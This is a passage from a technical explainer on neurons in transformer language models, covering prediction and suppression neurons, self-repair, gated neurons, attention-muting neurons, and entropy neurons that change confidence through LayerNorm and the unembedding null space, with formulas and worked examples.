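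Gurnee and colleagues found three common shapes among the entries of $e$. A prediction neuron raises a coherent set of tokens and leaves most others alone, and a suppression neuron lowers such a set. A partition neuron splits the whole vocabulary, raising one part and lowering the other. Three statistics tell these shapes apart. With $V$ tokens, mean effect $\bar e$ and standard deviation $s$, they are

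$$s^2=\frac1V\sum_k(e_k-\bar e)^2,\qquad \text{skew}=\frac1V\sum_k\Bigl(\frac{e_k-\bar e}{s}\Bigr)^3,\qquad \text{kurtosis}=\frac1V\sum_k\Bigl(\frac{e_k-\bar e}{s}\Bigr)^4.$$

The variance $s^2$ is large when the neuron moves many tokens. The fourth power in the kurtosis lets a few extreme tokens dominate the sum, so a neuron that acts on a small set scores high. The cube in the skew keeps the sign, which shows whether the extreme tokens go up or down. Idealised neurons in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have these values:

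| Neuron | Effect on logits | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 on 350 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.007 | 11.9 | 142 |
| Suppression | −1 on 350 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.007 | −11.9 | 142 |
| Partition | +1 on half the tokens, −1 on the other half | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Real neurons fit these types less exactly but are still recognisable. One prediction neuron in GPT-2 Medium raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which mostly appear as years. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an open parenthesis. A partition neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space, which usually start a new word, and lowers those of tokens that don't. To compare neurons of different sizes, the researchers replace each entry of $e$ with the cosine similarity between $w_{\text{out}}$ and the token's row of $W_U$.

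High kurtosis shows that a neuron acts on few tokens, but those tokens may be unrelated. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits the output weights of single neurons into several components, each tied to its own set of tokens. In a test of what the neuron promotes, removing one component made its tokens 87 to 90 percent less frequent, while removing a different component of the same neuron made those same tokens 14 to 24 percent more frequent. A neuron can therefore promote several separate sets at once, so judging whether its tokens form a coherent set requires looking at them.

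### Promotion first, suppression last

In all five GPT-2 Medium models, prediction neurons become steadily more common from about the midpoint of the network onwards, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them at the very end. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, which could have produced this pattern, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They got largely the same result. Geva and others had earlier described MLP layers as building predictions by promoting concepts. Gurnee and colleagues amend this account, adding that the late layers also build predictions by suppressing tokens.

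Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark found the same order across 11 models in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024). *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) extends this finding to looped models, which run one block of layers several times and then a final set once. It reports that prediction and suppression neurons in these models tend to be in the final set, although one model, Ouro, also has some in the repeated block.

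The number of such neurons in a model is much less certain than their location. Lad and colleagues report that nearly 15 percent of the neurons per layer in Phi models are prediction neurons and 25 percent are suppression neurons. Gerstner and Schütze, in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), counted 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons among the 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B, or about 0.5 percent together. Part of this gap probably comes from the cutoff. Gerstner and Schütze required an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of about 231 so that no prediction or suppression neuron would also count as a partition neuron. The idealised year neuron in the table has an excess kurtosis of 139, so it would not meet this cutoff.

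### Why suppression neurons fire before the tokens they suppress

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons, which lower the logits of a set of tokens, surprisingly fire far more often when the next token belongs to that set than when it doesn't. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years is more likely to fire just before "1970".

Their explanation is that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. For example, a neuron might fire in contexts like "She was born in". If these contexts make up 2 percent of a text, and a year follows 82 percent of them but only 0.2 percent of other contexts, the neuron will fire before 89 percent of all years and only 0.4 percent of other tokens, even though it makes the model less likely to predict a year.

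Lowering the probability of the right answer can still reduce the model's average loss. If the rest of the network puts the log-odds of a year at 3 in these contexts, the probability of a year is 0.953, which is too high. A suppression neuron that subtracts 1.5 from the log-odds lowers the probability to 0.818. The loss rises from 0.05 to 0.20 nats when a year follows, but falls from 3.05 to 1.70 nats when something else follows. The average loss over these contexts falls from 0.59 to 0.47 nats.

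GPT-2 Medium has many neurons that promote and many that suppress the same class of tokens. For example, several promote years and several suppress them. From this, Gurnee and colleagues derive what they call the ensemble hypothesis, that the promoting and suppressing neurons together would give a more robust and better calibrated estimate of whether a year comes next. This extends the idea that near-duplicate neurons average out their independent errors.

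Averaging out independent errors is a reason to have many neurons that promote the same token, but not to have others that suppress it. If four prediction neurons each add 1 to the logit of "years" with a typical error of 0.4, they add 4 in total with a typical error of 0.8, or 20 percent. Reversing the sign of one neuron lowers the total to 2 but leaves the error at 0.8, so the relative error rises to 40 percent, the same as for a single neuron. Suppression neurons need another justification, such as correcting an error that the prediction neurons share, or responding to something in the context that those neurons do not detect.

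The evidence so far comes from weights and activations. An ablation could test whether the suppression neurons improve calibration. If they do, mean-ablating progressively larger groups of year-suppression neurons should make the model increasingly overconfident about years, and ablating equally large neurons for other tokens should not. To test whether the neurons' errors are independent, one could collect contexts in which the model gives years the same total probability and check whether the neurons' remaining variation is correlated. A strong correlation would mean the neurons are closer to copies than to an ensemble.

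Lad and colleagues offer a rival description of the last layers as a stage of "residual sharpening", in which the model removes what it doesn't need for the next token. If sharpening were the only process, we would expect suppression neurons to fire mainly when the tokens they suppress are wrong. The neurons Gurnee and colleagues inspected fire mainly when one of those tokens is correct, which fits calibration better, though nobody has sorted all of a model's suppression neurons by whether they sharpen or calibrate.

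### Self-repair

Suppression late in the network also complicates ablation experiments. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, the logit of the model's preferred answer fell by less than the layer had been contributing, an effect researchers call self-repair.

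McGrath and colleagues traced this compensation to two changes downstream. Another attention layer sometimes contributed more, and late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the most likely token lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. When the researchers ablated layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from the MLP layers. Dropout, which might teach a network to cope with missing parts, cannot be the cause here because DeepMind trained this model without it.

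*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) explains how the MLP part of the effect can arise without any repair in the ordinary sense. If an early component adds 2 to a token's logit and a later one responds by subtracting 1.4, the net gain is 0.6. Removing the early component also removes the later one's response, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2. The difference of 1.4 looks like repair, but the network has only stopped suppressing the token. Ahmad and colleagues found the same kind of pre-existing opposition when they weakened verdict neurons step by step.

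Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible by replacing the outputs of single attention heads on ordinary text. In Pythia-160M, they replaced the output of one head just before the final MLP layer. On many of the tokens where that layer compensated most, the neuron that contributed most had been suppressing the correct token and now suppressed it less. This neuron varied with the text, and no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 percent of the selected tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that these may be suppression neurons, each handling its own class of tokens. That would explain the variation, and one could test it by checking whether the neurons that compensate when the next token is a year are the ones whose output weights suppress years.

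By Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, the final LayerNorm offsets about another 30 percent of a head's direct effect. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and enlarges the remaining logits. If the correct token has a logit of 15 and the divisor shrinks by 2 percent, the logit gains about 0.3. Removing a head that had been adding 0.5 to that logit then lowers it by only about 0.2.

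### Gated neurons can do both

The split into prediction and suppression neurons assumes that a neuron's activation is positive when it matters. That is a fair approximation for GPT-2 and Pythia. Llama, OLMo, Gemma and many other newer models use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights. In the common SwiGLU version, a neuron adds

$$\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}},\qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

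to the residual stream. Swish behaves much like GPT-2's activation function, and it turns negative readings into small negative numbers. With a gate reading of 2 and an input reading of −3, the activation is about −5.3, and the neuron lowers every token that its output weights point towards. With a gate reading of −1 and the same input reading, the activation is about +0.8 and the neuron raises them.

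Neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B can both suppress and promote the token "again". In *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) describe the neuron's output weights as pointing towards "again". On 67.7 percent of tokens the gate is positive and the input negative, so the neuron suppresses "again". In the strongest of these cases the next token is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". On another 17.3 percent both the gate and the input are negative, and the neuron promotes "again", most strongly where "again" would be a sensible continuation, as after "once". Searching only for the largest activations would have missed this second use.

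For their 2025 count, Gerstner and Schütze had to guess the usual sign of each neuron's activation. They assumed it was positive if the neuron's gate and input weights point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite directions. They call this guess "not very trustworthy", and it led them to list the "again" neuron as a prediction neuron, although its most common effect is suppression. The combined total of prediction and suppression neurons in OLMo-7B is therefore more reliable than the separate counts.

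The same study proposes comparing the direction a neuron reads with the direction it writes. An enrichment neuron writes roughly the direction it detects, strengthening that direction, while a depletion neuron writes the opposite, weakening it. In all 12 gated models the researchers examined, conditional enrichment neurons dominate the early-middle layers. In these neurons, $w_{\text{in}}$ resembles $w_{\text{out}}$, but the gate reads a largely different direction. In the last few layers, the typical neuron tends towards depletion.

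None of OLMo-7B's 243 typical depletion neurons count as suppression neurons, perhaps because of the sign rule, even though depletion at the end of the network seems to correspond to late suppression. Of the 243, 73 count as prediction neurons and 51 as partition neurons. GPT-2 differs too, as its neurons with nearly opposite input and output weights are mostly in the first quarter of the network, fire on most tokens and rarely recur across seeds. Findings about suppression in GPT-2 may therefore not apply unchanged to models with gated neurons. Gerstner and Schütze had not yet run ablations to show what depletion neurons contribute.

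### Neurons that mute attention heads

Some neurons act on an attention head in a later layer instead of directly on the logits. At each position, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over the current and earlier positions, takes a vector from each, and adds the weighted sum to the residual stream. Because the total weight is fixed, a head cannot attend to nothing. Many heads instead put most of their weight on the first token, usually a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker. No text precedes this marker, so the vector a head takes from it is the same for every passage and carries no information about the content.

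If that vector is short, attending to BOS turns the head down. Writing $a$ for the weight on BOS and $u_{\text{BOS}}$ for its vector, the head's output is

$$o=a\,u_{\text{BOS}}+(1-a)\,\bar u,$$

where $\bar u$ is the weighted average of the vectors from all other positions. For the median head in GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues found that the BOS vector was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. With lengths of 1 and 19.4, the output can be up to 10.2 long when half the weight is on BOS, but at most 1.9 when 95 percent is. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes the limiting case, called a dormant head, in which all the weight falls on a token whose vector is zero and the head adds nothing.

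Some attention heads seem to be switched off by default. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that appears to become active only when the previous token is an apostrophe.

An attention-deactivation neuron pushes a head towards BOS. A head scores each position by multiplying a query, computed from the current residual stream $r$ as $W_Q r$, with a key computed from that position. The score for BOS is $(W_Q r)^\top k_{\text{BOS}}$. When a neuron adds $n\,w_{\text{out}}$ to $r$, this score changes by $n$ times

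$$h=w_{\text{out}}^\top W_Q^\top k_{\text{BOS}},$$

if one ignores the normalisation before the head. Gurnee and colleagues scale $w_{\text{out}}$ to length 1 and compute $h$ for every pair of a neuron and a head. A large positive value suggests a neuron that mutes the head, and a large negative value one that activates it. Small changes in the score matter because the weights come from a softmax. If half the weight is on BOS, raising its score by 2 (after the head's usual scaling) increases its share to 88 percent.

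The formula can only screen for candidates, because the neuron also changes the scores of other positions, and raising every score equally doesn't change the attention weights. The researchers therefore tested the best candidates by ablation. For head 0 of layer 5, the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 is L4.3594 (neuron 3594). They deleted its contribution from the input to that head alone, at the current position only. They used tokens from the second half of each passage to avoid effects peculiar to short contexts. Where the neuron had been active, the deletion reduced the head's attention to BOS and increased the norm of its output, as the formula predicts. They give five more neuron-head pairs, three of which link different layer 14 neurons to the same head in layer 15.

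These experiments establish the mechanism for selected pairs in one of the five GPT-2 Medium models. They don't measure how much the muting improves next-token prediction, or show that the other four models have matching neurons. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze looked for neurons whose output weights have an absolute cosine similarity above 0.71 with the vector $W_Q^\top k_{\text{BOS}}$ of some head. By their sign rule, every neuron they found mutes its head. Many of these neurons are also partition neurons, and only four have no other role.

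A head that attends to the first token may still be active. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) contrasts switching a head off with a second use of such attention, found in small trained models, in which one position collects information and broadcasts it to the others. The vectors from that position keep their normal length, so a head that attends to it is active. One has to measure the length of each head's BOS vector before interpreting a high $h$ as deactivation.

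Some newer models can also turn heads down with an explicit gate or a learned "sink" parameter that takes up attention without adding anything to the head's output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that in DeepSeek-V4, which has a sink parameter, the first token still receives a substantial share of the surplus attention. A search for attention-deactivation neurons in such a model would have to count attention to both the sink parameter and the first token.

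## How an entropy neuron changes confidence without changing the answer

Some neurons in the last layer seem neither to promote nor to suppress any token. Their output weights are among the largest in the network, yet multiplying those weights by the unembedding matrix gives nearly the same small number for every token. They also cannot act on later attention heads, because there are none. This is puzzling because weight decay should have shrunk the weights of a neuron that does nothing.

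### Large weights, almost no effect on the logits

In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) came across such neurons while building a tool that graphs the flow of information through GPT-2. They ran GPT-2 Medium on 100 factual prompts, such as "The capital of Norway is", and noticed that some neurons were active every time. In each of the last six layers, at least one neuron was among the 100 most active of the layer's 4,096 more than 85 percent of the time. These neurons had exceptionally long output vectors, but converting those vectors into token probabilities gave a result closer to uniform than for other neurons, which suggested that the neurons do little to change the final prediction. Katz and Belinkov called them regularization neurons and guessed that they add something like a constant bias to the residual stream, but did not test this by intervening on the neurons.

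Gurnee and colleagues independently found neurons of this kind and proposed that they control entropy. Most of the neurons with the largest weights in their reference GPT-2 Medium model were start-of-text neurons. An exception was the neuron ranked fifteenth, L23.945 (neuron 945 in layer 23, the last layer). Its effect on the logits varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron in the model. The researchers suggested that it works through the final LayerNorm, bringing the logits closer together much as a higher temperature would.

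To test this, they fixed the neuron's activation at a series of values. For comparison, they did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers, excluding those with unusually large weights or unusually even effects on the logits. As the activation of L23.945 increased, the number LayerNorm divides by rose sharply and so did the average entropy, while the rank of the true next token mostly stayed the same. The loss went up or down depending on whether the model had been underconfident or overconfident.

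Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron one layer earlier, L22.2882, whose output weights point in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.886). Raising this neuron's activation made LayerNorm's divisor smaller and the predictions more confident. GPT-2 Small contains a pair with even stronger effects. They concluded that a model may have one or more "global uncertainty directions" in its residual stream.

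The researchers cautioned that the experiment shows what the neuron can do, not what the model uses it for, because the neuron may rarely or never reach the fixed values on real text. Raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered the entropy, which made them suspect a more complicated mechanism. The geometry of LayerNorm may explain these cases too.

### From added length to a higher temperature

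Write $\tilde x$ for the last residual stream vector after LayerNorm has subtracted the mean of its entries, and $d$ for the number of entries. The standard deviation of the entries is the length of $\tilde x$ divided by $\sqrt d$. If we fold LayerNorm's learned scales into $W_U$, write $b$ for the constant that its learned shifts add to the logits, and ignore the tiny $\epsilon$, the logits are

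$$z=\frac{\sqrt d}{\|\tilde x\|}\,W_U\tilde x+b.$$

Now suppose a neuron adds a vector $v$ that lies in the effective null space, meaning the directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. Treating "almost" as "exactly", so that $W_U v=0$, the product $W_U(\tilde x+v)$ is the same as $W_U\tilde x$. Only the length in the denominator changes:

$$z'=\frac{\sqrt d}{\|\tilde x+v\|}\,W_U\tilde x+b.$$

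Apart from $b$, every logit is now smaller by the same factor. The neuron has in effect divided the logits by a temperature

$$T=\frac{\|\tilde x+v\|}{\|\tilde x\|}.$$

If $v$ is perpendicular to $\tilde x$, Pythagoras' theorem gives $T=\sqrt{1+\|v\|^2/\|\tilde x\|^2}$. A temperature of 1.5 therefore requires the added vector $v$ to be $\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 1.12, times as long as the original vector $\tilde x$.

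We can check this by hand with a residual stream of four entries. Suppose the stream is (3, 1, −1, −3), which has a standard deviation of 2.24, and a token's row of $W_U$ is (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34). Their dot product is 8.94, and dividing by 2.24 gives a logit of 4. A neuron then adds (2.5, −2.5, −2.5, 2.5), which is perpendicular to the stream and to the token's row. The stream becomes (5.5, −1.5, −3.5, −0.5), and its dot product with the token's row is still 8.94. But its standard deviation rises to 3.35, so the logit falls to 2.67.

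Suppose that two other tokens have logits of 2 and 0, and that their rows are perpendicular to the added vector as well. The whole prediction then changes as follows:

| | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.44 nats |
| After | 2.67, 1.33, 0 | 0.750, 0.198, 0.052 | 0.69 nats |

The first token is still the most likely, but by a smaller margin. Whether this lowers the average loss depends on how often that token is right. If the original probabilities were correct, flattening them raises the average loss from 0.44 to 0.49 nats. If the three tokens actually follow 80, 15 and 5 percent of the time, the original prediction was overconfident, and flattening it lowers the average loss from 0.64 to 0.62 nats. This is why the loss could rise or fall in the experiment with fixed activations.

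The formula also explains why entropy neurons have large weights. A perpendicular vector half as long as the residual stream raises the temperature only to 1.12, and one a tenth as long raises it to 1.005. A neuron with ordinary weights would therefore barely change confidence in this way, even if it wrote entirely into the null space.

The order of the tokens can still change, because the constant $b$ does not shrink with the rest. For example, two tokens might have logits of 4.0 and 3.8, with $b$ contributing 0.5 to the second and nothing to the first. At a temperature of 1.5, the first falls to 2.67, while the second becomes 3.3/1.5 + 0.5 = 2.70 and overtakes it. This exception does not arise in the Llama models, because they use RMSNorm, which has no learned shift. In any model, a neuron that writes partly outside the null space will also change some logits directly. Even when the ranking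 stays the same, a chatbot that samples its words can produce different text. In the earlier example, it will pick the most likely token 75 percent of the time instead of 87.

### Why one neuron can push both ways

So far the added vector was perpendicular to everything already in the residual stream. In general, the squared length of a sum is

$$\|\tilde x+v\|^2=\|\tilde x\|^2+2\,\tilde x\cdot v+\|v\|^2.$$

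The middle term can be negative. The vector $\tilde x$ is the sum of a visible part, which affects the logits, and a part $u$ in the null space. The visible part is perpendicular to the null space, which contains $v$, so $\tilde x\cdot v$ equals $u\cdot v$. If the neuron writes in roughly the direction of $u$, the residual stream gets longer and the prediction flatter. If the neuron writes against $u$, it can shorten the residual stream, so that LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and the logits spread out.

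Suppose the visible part has length 8 and the null-space part has length 6, so the total length is 10. The table shows how the logits 4, 2 and 0 change when a neuron writes different amounts along the direction of $u$. Negative amounts point the opposite way.

| Amount written | Null-space part afterwards | Total length | Logits multiplied by | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 12 | 14.4 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
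| 0 | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0.44 |
| −6 | 0 | 8 | 1.25 | 0.30 |
| −12 | −6 | 10 | 1 | 0.44 |
| −18 | −12 | 14.4 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

A neuron that writes against $u$ therefore makes the model more confident only until it exactly cancels the null-space part. Beyond that, entropy rises again, and a write more than twice as long as $u$ leaves the model less confident than it was before the write.

It follows that "entropy neuron" and "anti-entropy neuron" do not describe fixed properties of a neuron's weights. L23.945 and L22.2882 write in nearly opposite directions, so if the residual stream usually has some length along the direction of the first, the first neuron will lengthen it and the second will shorten it, as Gurnee and colleagues observed. On a token where the null-space part happens to point the other way, raising L23.945 would at first lower the entropy. This could be the reason for their exceptions.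 To check it, one could sort the tokens by the sign of $u\cdot w_{\text{out}}$ and see whether the exceptions fall on the negative side. (L22.2882 sits a layer before the end, so the last layer might also react to it, which the formula leaves out.)

The existing null-space part also lets a neuron change the total length more with a write of the same size. In the example, writing an extra length of 1 along $u$ increases the total from 10 to 10.63, or about 6 percent, while writing the same length perpendicular to everything already there increases it to only 10.05, or half a percent. Several neurons that share one null-space direction can therefore change confidence with smaller weights than neurons that each use their own. The always-active neurons that Katz and Belinkov described could supply a constant baseline along such a direction if they write into the null space. Their idea of a constant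 bias would then be compatible with the entropy account, because the average activation would set a baseline temperature and variation around the average would adjust it for each token.

### Finding the directions that the unembedding matrix ignores

This account requires directions that add length without moving the logits, and neurons that write into them. Stolfo and colleagues looked for both in GPT-2 Small. They started with the neurons, using a measure based on the one that had singled out L23.945:

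$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w_{\text{out}})=\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{W_U\,w_{\text{out}}}{\|W_U\|_{\text{dim}=1}\,\|w_{\text{out}}\|}\right).$$

For each token in the vocabulary, the fraction gives the cosine similarity between the neuron's output weights and that token's row of $W_U$. The variance across tokens is close to zero if the neuron has almost no effect on any logit, or if it shifts all logits by nearly the same amount, which barely changes the softmax output. For comparison, the average variance for a random direction in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional space is at most 1/768, or about 0.0013.

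Because the formula divides by the length of $w_{\text{out}}$, LogitVar measures only the neuron's direction. A neuron with tiny weights can therefore score low and have no effect. To exclude such neurons, the researchers plotted LogitVar against the size of the weights and looked for final-layer neurons with low LogitVar and large weights. They selected six for closer study.

To see where these neurons write, they used the singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix, $W_U=U\Sigma V^\top$. For GPT-2 Small, this gives 768 mutually perpendicular directions $v_j$ in the residual stream, each with a singular value $\sigma_j$ that says how strongly the matrix responds to it. If a vector $y$ enters the matrix, the squared length of the resulting list of logits is

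$$\|W_U\,y\|^2=\sum_{j}\sigma_j^2\,(v_j\cdot y)^2.$$

A direction with a singular value of zero has no effect on the logits, however much a neuron writes along it. Stolfo and colleagues sorted the unembedding matrix's singular values from largest to smallest and found a sharp drop to nearly zero around number 755 of 768. The matrix therefore maps about a dozen directions to almost zero. The researchers call the space these directions span an effective null space, because the singular values are very small but not exactly zero.

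Training has produced a $W_U$ that makes almost no use of about 1.6 percent of the residual stream's dimensions when it scores tokens. The matrix's shape does not force this, because mapping 768 numbers to 50,257 leaves room for every direction to have its own effect on the logits. The output weights of all six selected neurons point almost exclusively into these nearly unused dimensions.

The researchers then gave each neuron a score for how much of it lies there. If the columns of $V_0$ are the $k$ directions with the smallest singular values, the null-space fraction of neuron $i$ is

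$$\rho_i=\frac{\|V_0^\top w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}\|}{\|w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}\|}.$$

The fraction $\rho$ ranges from 0, for a neuron that writes nothing into the null space, to 1, for a neuron that writes only into it. With $k=12$, the value used for GPT-2 Small, a random direction would have a $\rho$ of about $\sqrt{12/768}$, or 0.125. Because $\rho$ compares lengths, a neuron with a $\rho$ of 0.9 has 81 percent of its output weight vector's squared length in the null space.

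The choice of $k$ is easy to justify in GPT-2 Small because it matches the drop in the singular values. For LLaMA2 7B, Stolfo and colleagues used the bottom 40 of 4,096 directions, about 1 percent, and again found a distinct group of final-layer neurons that write mostly into them. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) later used LogitVar and $\rho$ to select entropy neurons to study how models copy from their context.

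### Holding the LayerNorm scale fixed

Small singular values and a high $\rho$ show that a neuron has little direct influence on the logits, but they do not show that it has any other influence. The neuron might be useless, although its large weights make that unlikely. Stolfo and colleagues therefore measured how much each neuron affects the loss and how much of that effect passes through LayerNorm's divisor.

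They mean-ablated each neuron, which turns the last residual stream vector $x$ into $x^{-i}$, and computed the loss in two ways. The total effect lets LayerNorm recalculate its divisor after the replacement:

$$\mathrm{TE}(i)=\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\bigl|\mathcal L(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x))-\mathcal L(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x^{-i}))\bigr|\Bigr].$$

The direct effect keeps the divisor at the value it had before the replacement:

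$$\mathrm{DE}(i)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\left|\mathcal L(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x))-\mathcal L\!\left(W_U\Bigl(\frac{x^{-i}-m(x^{-i})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\epsilon}}\odot\gamma+\beta\Bigr)\right)\right|\right].$$

The second formula differs from the first only in using $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ in place of $\mathrm{Var}(x^{-i})$. The quantity $1-\mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$ then serves as the share of the neuron's effect that acts through LayerNorm's rescaling.

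In the earlier example, suppose that an entropy neuron has flattened the logits from 4, 2, 0 to 2.67, 1.33, 0, that its average activation is zero, and that the first token is correct. Ablating the neuron while letting the LayerNorm divisor change restores the sharper prediction and lowers the loss from 0.288 to 0.143 nats, a total effect of about 0.14. If the divisor is held fixed, the logits don't change, because the removed vector has no effect on them through the unembedding matrix. The direct effect is therefore zero, and LayerNorm accounts for all of the total effect. For a neuron that adds to one token's logit and hardly changes the length of the residual stream, the total and direct effects would be nearly equal, and LayerNorm's share would be close to zero.

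On 25,600 tokens of web text, total and direct effects differed substantially for the six entropy neurons, but not significantly for the 100 randomly selected neurons. For some of the entropy neurons, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. LayerNorm accounts for roughly 80 percent of entropy neurons' effect on the loss in GPT-2 Small, but much less in some other models.

The small direct effect is expected, because the researchers selected the six neurons for having little direct influence on the logits. The much larger total effect is more informative, because it shows that these neurons do affect the output. The random neurons are an imperfect comparison, because most neurons have much smaller weights and could hardly change the length of the residual stream, whatever direction they wrote in. Controls with equally large weights and a low $\rho$ would show whether the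 effect depends on writing into the null space.

A second result partly fills this gap. Stolfo and colleagues compared $\rho$ with the share $1-\mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$ for every neuron in the last layer and found that the neurons with the largest null-space fractions were also those whose effects depended most on LayerNorm. They used this share rather than the size of the effect through LayerNorm because a neuron with large weights that strongly promotes one token also lengthens the residual stream. Such a neuron could have a large effect through LayerNorm even though it mainly acts directly on that token's logit. The share is high only if the direct effect is small compared with the total effect.

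Both formulas average the absolute change in loss, so they measure the size of a neuron's effect but not whether it helps. A neuron that lowered the loss by 0.1 nats on half of all tokens and raised it by 0.1 on the other half would score the same as one that lowered it by 0.1 on every token. The formulas also don't measure whether the most likely token changes. To test this, the researchers mean-ablated the final-layer neurons of LLaMA2 7B on 4,000 tokens and recorded the change in entropy and how often the most likely token changed. Ablating the neurons that depend on the normalisation step (RMSNorm in this model) changed the entropy with minimal effect on the top prediction. This is the most direct evidence that such neurons adjust confidence while mostly leaving the answer unchanged, and unlike the earlier experiment with fixed activations, it uses activations that occur on real text.

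### Why direct logit attribution misses the effect

The multiplication by the unembedding matrix that reveals prediction and suppression neurons is called direct logit attribution. When researchers apply it to a particular text, they hold the LayerNorm divisor fixed at the value recorded when the full model ran, so the components' contributions can be added together. But an entropy neuron works by changing the divisor, so the method gives it a contribution of nearly zero for every token.

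A formula from Rushing and Nanda shows how much is missing. Let $S$ be LayerNorm's divisor before an ablation, $S'$ the divisor afterwards, and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ the change in the component's direct contribution to a token's logit. If no later component responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Bigl(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Bigr)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

Direct logit attribution measures only $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$. That is the part of interest for most components, and the first term is a correction, but for an ideal entropy neuron $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is zero and the first term is the whole effect. In the example, ablating the neuron reduces the divisor by a third, so $S/S'$ is 1.5 and the top token's logit rises by half, from 2.67 back to 4, but direct logit attribution would show no change.

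The approximation is poor even for components that do write to the logits. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested it on every attention head of GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They compared each head's attributed contribution to the correct token's logit with the actual change when they subtracted the head's output after the last layer and let LayerNorm recalculate its divisor. The average error was 49 percent of the average size of the true effect. (They call this true change the direct effect. In the terms of Stolfo and colleagues it corresponds to the total effect, since the divisor is free to move.)

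An attribution that is off by half the size of the effect will often still identify the heads that matter most, but it would miss an entropy neuron altogether. Circuit analyses that treat LayerNorm as a fixed linear step, which Baroni and colleagues describe as the common practice, would miss it too. Such an analysis could trace every contribution to the top token's logit without explaining why the model gave that token 75 percent instead of 87. For the final layer, this is simple to fix by subtracting the neuron's output, recomputing the normalisation and comparing the two distributions.

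### The same directions in larger models

Other components also write to directions that barely affect the unembedding matrix's output. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values in LLaMA2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (256 of 5,120 directions in the 13B model). He called them dark, by analogy with dark matter, because signals there affect the prediction only indirectly. He suspected that the models use them to carry information about the whole text without disturbing the prediction of the next word.

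The experiments suggested that the dark signals instead help create an attention sink, a token that inactive heads attend to, as in GPT-2. In the 13B model, Cancedda removed the dark part of each MLP layer's output in turn and found that layer 3 depended on it heavily. At the first token of every text, this layer writes a very long, almost entirely dark vector that turns the token into a sink. The vector remains until the last few layers erase it and write the prediction for that position.

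To test whether dark signals at other positions matter too, Cancedda swapped them between texts, token by token. The first token was unaffected because its content is the same in every text. The swap caused no sudden jump in the loss, while removing the dark signals from the first token alone did. He concluded that dark signals mainly serve to support attention sinks.

This does not contradict the entropy account. The length of the dark vector sets the temperature, and an exchange may replace one vector with another of similar length. The experiment also tested for large increases in loss, so it could easily have missed a modest change in confidence that helps on some tokens and hurts on others. The locations differ too, since the sink vector matters at the first token and in the middle layers, while entropy neurons write in the last layer at any position. In both cases, a model can store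 a long vector in these directions with almost no direct effect on which word comes next.

Cancedda also provides a rough limit on how far neurons could raise confidence by cancelling this length. Across ordinary tokens in the 13B model, the dark part of the residual stream was on average less than 0.75 times as long as the rest. At a ratio of 0.75, which the table of lengths above also uses, removing all of the dark part would shorten the residual stream by a fifth and multiply the logits by 1.25. A neuron can always add more length, so this mechanism gives a model far more room to lower its confidence than to raise it.

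## How the effect varies between models, and what happens without LayerNorm

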